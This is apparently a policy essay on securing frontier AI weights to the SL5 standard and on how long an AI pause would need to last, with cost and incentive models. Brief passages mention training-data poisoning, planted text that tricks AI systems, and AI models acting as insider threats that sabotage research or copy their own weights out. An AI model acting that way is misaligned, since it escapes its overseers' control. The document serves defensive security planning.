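Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An attacker who controls the server around the chip may be able to read them then. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside themselves, block the rest of the server from reading their memory, and encrypt anything confidential before it leaves the chip.

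Each chip would also carry a secret key from the factory, which would let it prove which chip it is and what software it has started with. Another machine could then check this before sending it any weights. Connections between chips would be encrypted, and chips might erase their data if they detected someone opening them. These features would protect against an attacker who has taken over a server, tapped the wiring inside a data centre or got hold of the hardware. They would presumably also make faults harder to find, because engineers couldn't look into a chip's memory with their usual tools.

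No chip on the market does all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to protect memory and check code, and makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attacks. A company can't add the missing features later because the manufacturer has to design them into the chip.

Operations that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. A chip might check that every operation has a valid signature and still run the operations in an order that reveals secret data. One possible solution is for the chip to accept only approved sequences. Another is to merge many small operations into a few larger ones that experts have checked as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues call both approaches promising, but they don't know whether either will work for training and research, where the calculations change often.

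Security experts consider this kind of hardware important. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and officials to rank possible improvements in AI security. Hardware that protects weights and other sensitive data while a computer uses them came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing, but they disclosed no interest in secure chips. The ranking doesn't show whether anyone can build this hardware soon.

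### Buildings, staff and suppliers

If attackers can't get in through the network, they may try to enter the building. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical security rules on those for the rooms where American officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are normally forbidden, and people enter one at a time through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Alarms cover every entrance, and guards must respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the secret material.

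Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is doing. The building has radio shielding and filters on its power supply to stop a spy from picking up these signals outside. The racks that hold covered models have their own shielding, which cuts the signals' power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

These rules apply to every place where someone can reach the private network, including offices. Researchers could therefore stay in San Francisco, which matters because few would move to a data centre in the desert, as Thiergart said in her talk. But they would work in a sealed room without phones, wireless devices or video calls. It is still unclear how much shielding is necessary, whether an enclave needs its own building or only a room, and whether the company's security chief can credibly certify the result.

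Once the building is secure, a spy's easiest way in may be to get a job there. The draft standard sorts positions into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long questionnaire modelled on the one for American security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the middle level must report foreign contacts, staff one level higher must also announce their travel, and those at the top accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

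A company could still miss a spy, so two people, at least one with the highest clearance, have to approve every important operation on the weights. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit or deceive both, or bypass the rule.

The design seems to need many more people with the highest clearance than may be intended. It reserves that clearance for the few who look after the weights, but it also requires an escort for anyone with a lower clearance who enters a protected room. Since the private network can be reached only from those rooms, ordinary researchers would need either the highest clearance or a constant escort. If 500 researchers worked there with one escort for every five, the company would need 100 escorts with the highest clearance.

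Private vetting has limits that more money won't remove. A company can't search government intelligence files, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois limit how closely it can monitor its employees. AI companies also employ many foreign citizens in technical roles, some of whom they could not easily replace. Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the industry. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 or the government has to take part.

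An attacker could also tamper with a chip at the factory and so bypass all the protection it later provides. The company would keep a list of trusted manufacturers, pass its security rules on to their subcontractors and inspect parts, for example with X-rays. It would also buy from several suppliers where it could. It would encrypt links between sites with two devices in a row, each from a different maker, so that a flaw in one didn't expose the traffic.

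Inspections can easily miss a small number of altered parts. Thiergart and colleagues require tests on a sample of AI chips before the company accepts a delivery. Suppose that 10 chips in a hypothetical delivery of 100,000 have been altered and the company tests 1,000. Even if the test detects every altered chip in the sample, the company has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one. Moving production to the United States might reduce this risk, but Thiergart thinks there isn't time.

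Training data is part of the supply chain too. An attacker can plant text on the web that gives a model trained on it a hidden flaw, or that tricks an AI system into doing something harmful when the system reads it. Under the draft standard, everything from outside waits in the staging area until an automated scan clears it, and people review what the scan flags. Researchers therefore have to wait longer for new data. Thiergart and colleagues say that no existing method reliably detects such material from a sophisticated attacker, so the standard requires companies to fund research on the problem, which may not have a solution.

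AI models could also become insider threats. A model that pursued goals of its own might sabotage research or try to copy its weights to another computer. Isolation and limits on outbound data would also help against this threat, but the first version of the standard contains no measures designed specifically for it.

### Why algorithmic insights are harder to protect

Nearly all of these protections work best when the secret is a large file in a known place. With an outbound limit of 10 kB/s, a 2 TB model would take about six years to copy out. But the same limit lets through 864 MB a day, or more than 400,000 pages of plain text, so it does little to protect a valuable research idea that may fit on one page.

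Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 techniques for stealing algorithmic insights. Most came from RAND's earlier study of model weights, but they added six, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning it from former employees, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. Such methods would be almost useless for stealing weights, which are terabytes of numbers.

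The experts worried most about employees. A researcher might accidentally reveal too much at a conference or a party, and a company can't erase what an employee knows when they leave for a competitor. Even amateurs could use several of the attack techniques, which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

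The main defence is to divide research into compartments, so that each person learns only what their work requires. RAND's five security levels for insights require progressively stricter compartmentalisation.

| Insight level | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices | Very small |
| 2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it | Small |
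| 3 | Formal compartments, monitoring for insiders, no personal devices or removable storage | Noticeable |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments, strict travel rules, checks on people leaving work areas | Changes how the whole company works |
| 5 | No remote work, no person in more than one top compartment, housing on site | Severe limits on work and private life |

Compartments are especially harmful to AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas. Someone who has found a better way to choose training data may need to know how the model's architecture is changing, but at the highest security level the people working on the architecture may be in a different compartment. In her talk, Thiergart said that the extreme compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

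AI tools can also leak information between compartments. A coding assistant that has read all of the company's code may reveal one team's method to another team, or to a spy on that team. At the fourth level, staff therefore can't use coding assistants that run on outside computers. The company would still have to restrict what its own assistants could read, which would make them less useful.

The experts disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth the cost, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered physical measures such as soundproof rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary. The intelligence experts may know more about what intelligence services can do, but they are also used to workplaces that put secrecy before speed.

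### Whether any defence can stop a top state

Some security specialists think even the full design would fail. In the comments on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, one commenter argued that a company needs "state proof" security once AI makes its research ten times faster. Another, jbash, who used to work in formal security, replied that no such security exists.

The first commenter then defined security as state-proof if one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. This is much weaker than saying that nobody could ever steal them. If the risk stayed constant, a state would still have a 23 to 43 per cent chance of success over five years.

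A two-year goal makes sense while AI is advancing quickly, because a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. It is less suitable for a long pause, because the best existing model stays valuable if nobody builds better ones, and the company has to protect it for the whole pause and some time afterwards.

jbash doubted that even the two-year goal was realistic for a file in constant use. He said that RAND's study had left out standard techniques of espionage, and that written standards tend to treat security as a matter of following rules, although nobody may know how to write a complete set of rules. This is a serious objection. A laboratory can follow its list of approved software perfectly and still lose its weights if a program on the list has a flaw that every reviewer missed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise warn that their own list of techniques is incomplete.

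One reply is that some defences don't depend on knowing every attack technique. A hardware cap on outbound data limits even a thief who uses a method the defenders haven't anticipated, as long as the weights have to leave through the capped channel. An attacker would have to defeat the cap or physically remove the data, and guards and vetting make both harder. Thiergart also makes the more modest claim that the whole effort can at least make attacks far more expensive. A state will steal fewer models if each theft takes years and a billion dollars.

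jbash's other objection was that companies would never adopt the measures. He agreed that isolation and strict control of suppliers were necessary, but in his experience organisations refuse such demands, put in something much weaker and call it equivalent. He thought security this strict would practically shut a company down and leave the field to competitors that didn't bother with it. He therefore preferred to prepare for the consequences of a theft, though he doubted that companies would do that either.

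This objection would be weaker if a shared rule bound all the leading companies. But the rule would need inspectors who can recognise a weak substitute, because a company could set its limit on outbound data as high as 10 Gbit/s and still truthfully report that it had a limit.

Testing could settle part of the argument, but probably not the 80 to 90 per cent figure. If government teams with a top state's skills attacked a finished enclave ten times and failed every time, that would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 26 per cent per attempt. Even ten tests are unlikely, because each realistic one could take years and cost up to a billion dollars. But a single successful attack would show the laboratory a weakness that it could fix before a real thief found it.

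## How long top-level protection takes and how long a pause would need to be

SL5 requires chips, buildings and vetted staff that no laboratory can obtain in a few weeks. The length of a useful pause therefore depends on how much of this work remains, how fast laboratories can do it and how soon developers would otherwise build a dangerous model. Public estimates and targets for SL5 range from about two to five years, and all rest on expert judgement.

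### Published estimates

The longest estimate comes from Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study that defined the five security levels. They wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". The five-year figure is an example rather than a forecast, and it includes research and development as well as installation.

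The study named three efforts that developers should begin soon: physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights, and isolated networks for training and research. It gave one figure for all of this work, so it doesn't show how long each effort would take. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, a 2024 article that draws on an interview with Nevo and Lahav, repeated the five-year figure without the "e.g.", but this was the same estimate, not an independent one.

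Nevo and colleagues were much more optimistic about eight urgent priorities, and thought developers could achieve most of them "within about a year given prioritization". These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people use the weights, watching for insider threats and hiring outside experts to simulate attacks. Most of the eight appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3, so a year is a rough guide to how long the core of SL3 would take, but not the whole level. None of the estimates here gives a separate figure for SL4.

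Under Nevo's 2025 plan for IFP, the White House would coordinate the work of several government departments "over the next 2–3 years". The plan sets no date for achieving SL5, and the full-scale data centre, which comes after a feasibility study and pilot sites, could easily take longer than those 2–3 years.

In May 2025 Thiergart said the SL5 Task Force wanted to give American laboratories the option of SL5 "within the coming three years", or sooner if possible, which meant by May 2028. By March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues were aiming for 2028 or 2029, which pushed the latest target date back by more than a year. A laboratory would then need up to six months to switch SL5 on. If the preparations finished at the end of 2029 and a laboratory acted immediately, it would have SL5 by the middle of 2030.

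RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that SL5 facilities for running finished models "can be implemented today using proven technologies". Two years earlier, RAND had judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Both findings can be true because the new facilities would do much less than a laboratory needs. Their software would be fixed, their connections limited and physical access restricted, so a company could protect a finished model there but could not do ordinary research or train the next one. The facilities would also take time to build, even with existing technology, since RAND still recommends starting detailed design and building prototypes.

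A site of this kind would suit a general halt on training fairly well, because all the weights that needed protection during the halt would belong to finished models. The harder facility, where people can train and experiment, would not have to be ready until training resumed.

These estimates are less independent than they look. Nevo led both the RAND study and the IFP plan, and the task force took its definition of SL5 from RAND. The 2024 study and the 2026 draft standard acknowledge several of the same experts, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. RAND's five years, counted from mid-2024, would end in mid-2029, within the task force's range, but this agreement is weak confirmation because many of the same people were involved in both estimates. Nobody can check the estimates against experience either, because, according to the IFP plan, no existing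 facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top state's best efforts.

### Where developers stand

How much work remains also depends on what developers have already done. Public evidence about this is thin and mostly old. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that frontier developers had not yet fully carried out even the eight urgent priorities.

The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, given while RAND was still working out the requirements, reported that Anthropic's security team had grown in two years from two part-time people to a few dozen, and that the company planned to double it again soon. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is at least two dozen security staff, or 5 per cent of all employees if that is more, and for SL4 it is about 100. By this measure Anthropic was then near SL3 and short of SL4. But staff numbers are a weak measure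 of how well the weights are protected, and these figures are now out of date.

Developers' security promises in 2025 were modest. Nevo noted in the IFP plan that Google DeepMind intended to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates, insiders or states. He found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company can do more than it promises, so these policies don't show how secure either company was.

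The evidence from 2026 is vaguer. In a July report for RAND on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices similar to the lower-level measures. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more definite about the upper levels, warning in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states.

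A reasonable guess is that the leading developers have most of SL1 and SL2, part of SL3, and little of what SL4 and SL5 add. The uncertainty about SL3 has a limited effect on how long a pause would need to be. A company that has completed SL3 is perhaps a year of work ahead of one that is halfway there, but both would still need new chips and buildings for SL5.

### Work that money and AI can speed up

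The software work could be sped up the most. The IFP plan estimates that leading AI laboratories have up to billions of lines of code. If a specialist can review 200 lines an hour and works 1,800 hours a year, reviewing one billion lines would take about 2,800 person-years. A company could divide that work among more people or hand part of it to AI.

A company can also reduce the code it has to check. At SL4, RAND wants the security-critical software to be small enough for people to inspect all of it, often by hand. RAND expects popular machine-learning software to fail a strict review because it relies on so many other programs. The company would have to make a very large effort to secure that software or write its own replacement, though AI coding tools could help with either task.

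Nevo wants DARPA, the American military's research agency, to develop tools that replace insecure parts of a program without changing what the program does. He also wants it to make formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as specified, usable by companies that have no specialists in it. Both projects depend mostly on computing and skilled labour, so a pause that freed engineers and chips could speed them up.

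The evidence that AI already speeds up security work is indirect. The IFP plan cites a rise in the share of companies using AI to manage cybersecurity from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. It also cites claims by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote as much as 30 per cent of their code. These figures show that companies use the tools, but not that they finish a secure system any sooner. Even if an AI model finds a flaw in a minute, someone still has to repair the flaw, test the repair and install it everywhere.

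Some security rules also slow work down deliberately. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to notice a malicious change. An AI model can prepare a hundred changes in an hour, and their waiting periods can overlap, but the rule would still delay each change by at least a day.

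Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may plant material designed to fool the AI systems that review or strengthen code. A company would therefore need people to check at least some of the AI's security work, and the speed of those checks would limit how fast the work could go.

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose software makes up 60 per cent of the remaining security work and AI does it five times as fast. The software would then take 12 per cent of the original total time and the other work would still take 40 per cent, so the whole job would go about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI finished the software instantly, the job would go only 2.5 times as fast. These figures assume that the tasks are done one after another. If they are done at the same time, slow building construction can mean that faster software work saves no time.

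### Work with a fixed lead time

Chips have some of the longest lead times. Thiergart and colleagues write that security features in hardware "require years to develop" and that companies have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. After tapeout, when the manufacturer sends the finished design to the factory, even a larger order can't get a feature added to that chip. If a chipmaker settled a new design every two years, a laboratory that missed the deadline by a month would wait almost two years for the next one, and then longer while the manufacturer finished, produced and tested the chip.

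Research on better hardware also ends well before a product exists. In the IFP plan, Nevo wants government-funded research on secure AI hardware to reach at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. At that level, engineers have tested components under realistic conditions, but a manufacturer still has to turn them into products it can sell in large numbers.

Software can sometimes replace a missing hardware feature. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a laboratory allow only merged operations that experts have checked. The laboratory could then guard against harmful combinations itself instead of waiting for the chipmaker, although its software might become more complicated. But software can't stop someone from opening a chip and reading its memory, so the laboratory would still have to wait for some hardware protections.

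Buildings take time because each stage depends on earlier ones. The company needs to know what protection requires before it draws the plans, and it can learn from a pilot site before it builds at full scale. Overlapping the stages would save time, but the main building might then include a design mistake that the pilot would have revealed. The plans matter because shielding against radio signals is part of the construction, and the choice of site affects how many layers of fences and guards can surround the computers. According to IAPS, building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

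Converting an existing building may offer the best chance of saving time. Nevo's feasibility study would look for suitable government and commercial sites. He also suggests that the government could keep a reserve of critical AI components, as it does with oil, so that a company that suddenly needed trusted parts wouldn't have to wait for them to be made.

Spending more on staff vetting shortens the queue but not each investigation. Suppose vetting one person takes four months and a company has enough investigators to handle 100 cases at a time. Vetting 500 employees would take 20 months. With five times as many investigators it would take four months, and more money wouldn't reduce that much further without making the checks less thorough. The draft standard allows provisional access with additional safeguards during an investigation, so some people could start earlier.

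The supply of experienced security staff is harder to increase. For SL4, RAND calls for a team with at least ten people who have personally dealt with capable state hackers, in both attack and defence. If five companies paused together and all tried to reach SL4, they would need at least 50 such people at once. Higher salaries might draw some experts out of government, but would mostly move the same experts from one company to another.

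### How long the pause must be

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. It uses five quantities:

- S is the number of years of security work left at normal speed.
- T is the number of years until a dangerous model arrives if nobody pauses.
- a is the speed of security work during the pause, where 1 is normal.
- c is the speed of capability work during the pause, where 1 is again normal.
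- P is the length of the pause in years.

During the pause, developers complete aP years' worth of security work and cP years' worth of capability work. Afterwards, T − cP years remain before the dangerous model arrives, and security work continues at normal speed. To finish in time, developers need aP + T − cP to be at least S. Rearranging gives:

P ≥ (S − T) / (a − c)

This holds only if a is greater than c and cP is at most T. If cP is greater than T, the dangerous model arrives before the pause ends.

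Suppose S is 5 years, as in RAND's example, T is 1.5 years, and c is 0.25 because some research continues during the pause. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Without a pause, the dangerous model would arrive 3.5 years before the security work was finished.

If the pause doubles the speed of security work (a = 2), it has to last two years. In that time developers do four years' worth of security work and half a year's worth of capability work. The dangerous model is then still a year away, which leaves just enough time for the last year of security work.

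If security work continues at its normal speed (a = 1), the pause has to last about 4.7 years. If it slows to half speed (a = 0.5), no pause is long enough, because the dangerous model arrives after six years even with the pause still in force, and by then developers have done only three of the five years' work. With these inputs, a pause can succeed only if security work keeps at least 83 per cent of its normal speed. Its speed depends largely on how much developers invest in it during the pause.

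A stricter pause makes slow security work less damaging. If capability work stopped completely (c = 0), the pause would have to last 1.75 years with security work at double speed, 3.5 years at normal speed and seven years at half speed. If capability work only slowed to half its normal pace (c = 0.5), the pause would have to last about 2.3 years with security work at double speed, and no length would be enough at normal speed. An agreement that only halved the pace of AI development would therefore need much faster security work to succeed.

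The estimate of S matters just as much. If three years of work remained, roughly the later end of the task force's target, the pause would have to last about ten months at double speed or two years at normal speed. If seven years remained, the pause would have to last 3.1 years at double speed and would fail at normal speed. The published estimates are too rough to rule out either case, so it is risky to fix the length of a pause in advance, a problem that a resumption condition avoids.

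T should also end when developers begin training the dangerous model, because a thief can copy the weights during training. If training started six months earlier than the 1.5 years assumed above, T would be only one year. The pause would then have to last about 2.3 years at double speed. At normal speed it would fail, because developers would have done only four of the five years of work when dangerous training began.

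In the model, pausing immediately works as well as pausing shortly before the dangerous AI system, provided that security work continues at normal speed until then. A later pause has the advantage that people know more about the danger and the remaining work. But if developers neglected security before and after the pause, they would have to do all five years of work during it, which would take 2.5 years at double speed or five years at normal speed.

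### The effect of lead times

The model has so far treated security as work that can always go faster. Suppose that a secure data centre needs four years from the start of the pause, whatever anyone spends on it. A pause of length P delays the dangerous model by (1 − c)P years, so the model arrives after T + (1 − c)P years. If L is the lead time of the data centre, developers also need:

T + (1 − c)P ≥ L

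With a lead time of four years and the other inputs unchanged, the pause has to last about 3.3 years. That is 16 months longer than the two-year pause the other security work would need at double speed. The building adds nothing at normal speed, because the other work already needs 4.7 years.

Speeding up security work therefore shortens the pause only up to a point, which in this example is 1.3 times normal speed. Beyond that, a company would still have to wait for the building, even if it hired thousands of engineers and gave them the best AI tools.

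Starting construction early would shorten the required pause much more. If work on the data centre had begun a year before the pause, three years of its lead time would remain, and the pause would have to last two years instead of 3.3. The pause shortens by more than a year because capability work continues slowly during it, so each year of pause delays the dangerous model by only nine months.

### What six weeks would buy

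With a = 2 and c = 0.25, a six-week pause gives developers the equivalent of 10.5 extra weeks of security work before the dangerous model arrives. That would close about 6 per cent of the example's shortfall of 3.5 years, or 182 weeks. The dangerous model would arrive 4.5 weeks later, so a data centre that was going to be ready 2.5 years too late would still be about 2.4 years late.

A training delay at one company would probably achieve less. If the company's other research kept capability work going at three-quarters of its normal speed, the six weeks would be equivalent to only 7.5 weeks of extra security work, and a rival might still produce the dangerous model first.

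But the model values every week of security work equally, when some weeks are worth far more than others. For SL3, RAND suggests giving no more than 50 people direct access to the weights, on an isolated network, and allowing no more than 20 to make authorised copies. A company with long access lists could probably shorten them and delete forgotten copies within six weeks. If a foreign intelligence service had already recruited someone on the old list, this could prevent a theft that would otherwise happen years before a secure building was ready.

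### If SL4 is enough

A pause could be much shorter if developers needed only SL4. RAND's benchmark for that level requires a separate, guarded setup for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, and simple devices between the weights and the outside world. A company could build those devices from reprogrammable chips already on the market. The company wouldn't need the full radio shielding of SL5. RAND also asks for chips that protect weights during use, but only once such chips are available. However, RAND suspects that standard cloud services couldn't meet the requirements, so a company that rents computers from a cloud provider might have to move elsewhere or find a provider willing to build a custom setup.

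Suppose SL4 would take 2.5 years of work and has a two-year lead time, while SL3 would take one year. The SL3 figure loosely follows RAND's estimate for its urgent priorities, and the SL4 figures are invented. The table keeps T at 1.5 years and c at 0.25, and uses the earlier figures for SL5, including the four-year lead time.

| Speed of security work in the pause | Pause needed for SL3 | Pause needed for SL4 | Pause needed for SL5 |
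|---|---|---|---|
| Double | None | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| Normal | None | 16 months | 4.7 years |
| Half | None | 4 years | No length is enough |

In this example, developers could reach SL3 without a pause if they prioritized it. A pause of about a year would help them reach SL4, and even slow progress would eventually be enough.

SL4 protects against a state's standard operations, but not the handful it cares about most. If a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, a rival state would probably make stealing it a top priority. SL4 might then stop most countries and most state-backed hacking groups, but not the one or two intelligence services with the greatest resources. It would be enough on its own only if those services had more important targets or already had comparable models.

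SL4 could still be a useful stage on the way to SL5. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but says a company that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to begin the slowest measures of the higher levels immediately. A laboratory could order chips and start constructing a building for SL5 while its security engineers worked on SL4, which would better protect its existing models in the meantime.

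### A short pause after long preparation

The pause can be much shorter if the chips, buildings and staff are ready before it begins. Suppose a laboratory learns that a dangerous model is three months away and needs only the task force's six months to switch on SL5. If S and L are both half a year, T is a quarter of a year, a is 1 and c is 0.25, a four-month pause would be enough.

One missing part could undo much of this advantage. If the laboratory's secure building needed another year, the pause would have to last a year, however quickly the staff finished everything else.

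## Whether developers would invest in security during a pause

How long a pause has to last depends partly on how much developers choose to spend on security during it. A pause could let developers spend on security without falling behind competitors, but most of the harm from a theft would still fall on other people.

### A two-developer example

Strong security costs a developer money and slows its research. In return, the developer keeps its trade secrets and avoids a scandal. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, suggests that it may also become the company the American government prefers to work with. But if a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm.

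In a simple model, two equally strong developers each decide whether to invest in security. The security costs 1 in cash and is worth 4 to the developer that has it. If only one invests, its research slows and its rival takes business worth 5 from it. If both invest, they slow down equally and neither takes business from the other. The table shows how much one developer gains or loses compared with neither investing.

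| | Rival invests | Rival doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer invests | 3 | −2 |
| Developer doesn't invest | 5 | 0 |

The developer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, the developer is better off not investing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival invests, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival doesn't. The rival reasons the same way, so neither invests and both get 0, although each would get 3 if both invested.

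Two companies that compete for years can sometimes escape the dilemma if each invests for as long as the other does. A company that stopped investing would gain 2 in that round and lose 3 in every later one. But this works only if each company can see whether the other is investing, and AI companies can't easily see how well their rivals protect their weights.

In a pause that covers both developers, neither is making its models more capable, so investing in security carries no speed penalty. Each developer then gains 4 minus the cash cost by investing, whatever its rival does. At a cost of 1, the gain is 3, and a developer would invest at any cost below 4.

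An agreed slowdown could have the same effect if it reduced the penalty enough. The developer invests whenever its benefit minus the cash cost, which is 3 here, exceeds the penalty. If a slowdown halved the penalty to 2.5, the developer would get 0.5 from investing alone, compared with 0 if neither company invested. It would get 3 from investing alongside its rival, compared with 2.5 if only the rival invested. A training delay at only one company wouldn't slow its rival, so most of the penalty would remain.

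Developers may not pay for expensive security measures when most of the benefit goes to other people. If a set of measures costs 10, is worth 4 to the developer and spares other people harm worth 20, society would gain 14 but the developer would lose 6, so it wouldn't pay for them even during a pause. The measures required for SL5 may well fit this description.

Anthropic's account fits the example fairly well. Its ASL-3 standard, introduced in 2025, protects weights mainly against non-state attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had adopted ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that stronger protection might be impossible without collective action. A company with an interest in avoiding costly commitments might say this even if it weren't true. But a former member of its security team reached a similar view in the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*,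 predicting that existing incentives might lead companies to reach SL3 or perhaps SL4, but not SL5.

He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. That implies costs of about $15 billion, so a third would be about $5 billion a quarter, nearly three times the operating profit. The share is probably lower now, because AI companies have grown greatly since 2024 and the cost of a shielded building doesn't rise with the company's revenue.

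### What else a pause would change

Developers could keep selling their existing models during most kinds of pause, so revenue wouldn't stop. They could also use the chips that had been training new models to serve more customers. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, enough to spend $5 billion a quarter on security for more than six years. At least for Anthropic, investment in security during a pause would depend more on whether it was willing to pay than on whether it could.

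Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter. According to thezvi, this was slow for the company, partly because of stronger competing models. A shared pause would stop rivals from releasing better models, so fewer customers would have a reason to switch. A company that paused alone could lose customers faster.

Some proposals would also cut existing sales. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that all frontier developers pause whenever one developer's model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities in tests. The developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. Such a pause could remove much of the income that pays for security.

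Long contracts make slow growth harder to afford. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those deals. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, about $67 billion a year, the contracts would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it. A company in that position would want the pause to be as short as possible and would want to spend no more on security than it had to.

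Investors might press for the same thing, although they have little formal power at Anthropic, where a single share that the founders control carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. By thezvi's reading, the company told investors in its share prospectus that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI systems helped to build their successors. Investors who bought shares on that basis would be paying for the work that a pause stops.

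Researchers may leave too, especially if much of their pay depends on a rising share price. In a general halt they would have few better places to go, but in a narrower pause they could join a developer that was still training models. They would take algorithmic insights with them, so a pause might make weights more secure but ideas more likely to leak. A company could reduce the risk by giving researchers other interesting work, such as testing whether they can do their jobs inside an isolated network.

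A pause could also change how much security is worth to the developer. Part of the benefit of 4 comes from keeping secrets from competitors, and a competitor that can't train new models has less use for them. If the benefit fell to 2, the developer would still pay 1 for security but would no longer pay 3. But the best existing model would stay valuable for longer, which would give the developer more reason to protect it from buyers and thieves outside the pause.

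A pause also wouldn't completely remove the speed penalty. Engineers who spend the pause on security aren't designing the next model, so a rival that used the time for planning could resume with a head start. If that head start were worth more than 3, neither developer in the example would invest, just as before the pause. The dilemma is therefore weaker if the pause restricts research as well as large training runs.

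Developers also know that the race will resume after the pause. A company may be willing to buy guards, cameras and monitoring software, which barely slow research, but reluctant to build an isolated network that will slow research for years once the pause ends. It would then spend a lot on security without getting much closer to stopping an attack by a state.

### What developers have promised

Developers' written promises give some idea of what they would do without further pressure. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic required strong protection for ASL-3 models against non-state attackers, but not against states that specifically targeted the company. It activated the ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4 that month as a precaution, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

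Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one, according to Anthropic's change log, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that bypassed the safeguards than from theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights.

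AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic changed the rule because it couldn't meet the old one, but offers no direct evidence. It also objects that many outside attackers can take over an employee's computer or account, so a laboratory vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised that a future standard, ASL-4, would protect weights against states, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026 before defining that standard. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could replace a large team of top researchers or that has doubled the pace of AI progress.

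Anthropic's plan for such AI doesn't specify a security level. The company promises ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development, tests of its safeguards and reports that outsiders review. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the rewritten policy, thezvi objects that Anthropic describes the recommendations as what safety requires, so by its own account anything less must be insufficient.

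Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This first promise may rarely apply, since American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The second situation is when strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

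Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors directly addresses the two-developer example. Under that promise, Anthropic would accept a payoff of 3 instead of taking 5 if its rival invests. But one company still has to invest first and prove it, and if every company made the same promise, each could wait for the others.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it doesn't treat as binding. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027. But it says its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so it may have models that need these improvements before it completes them.

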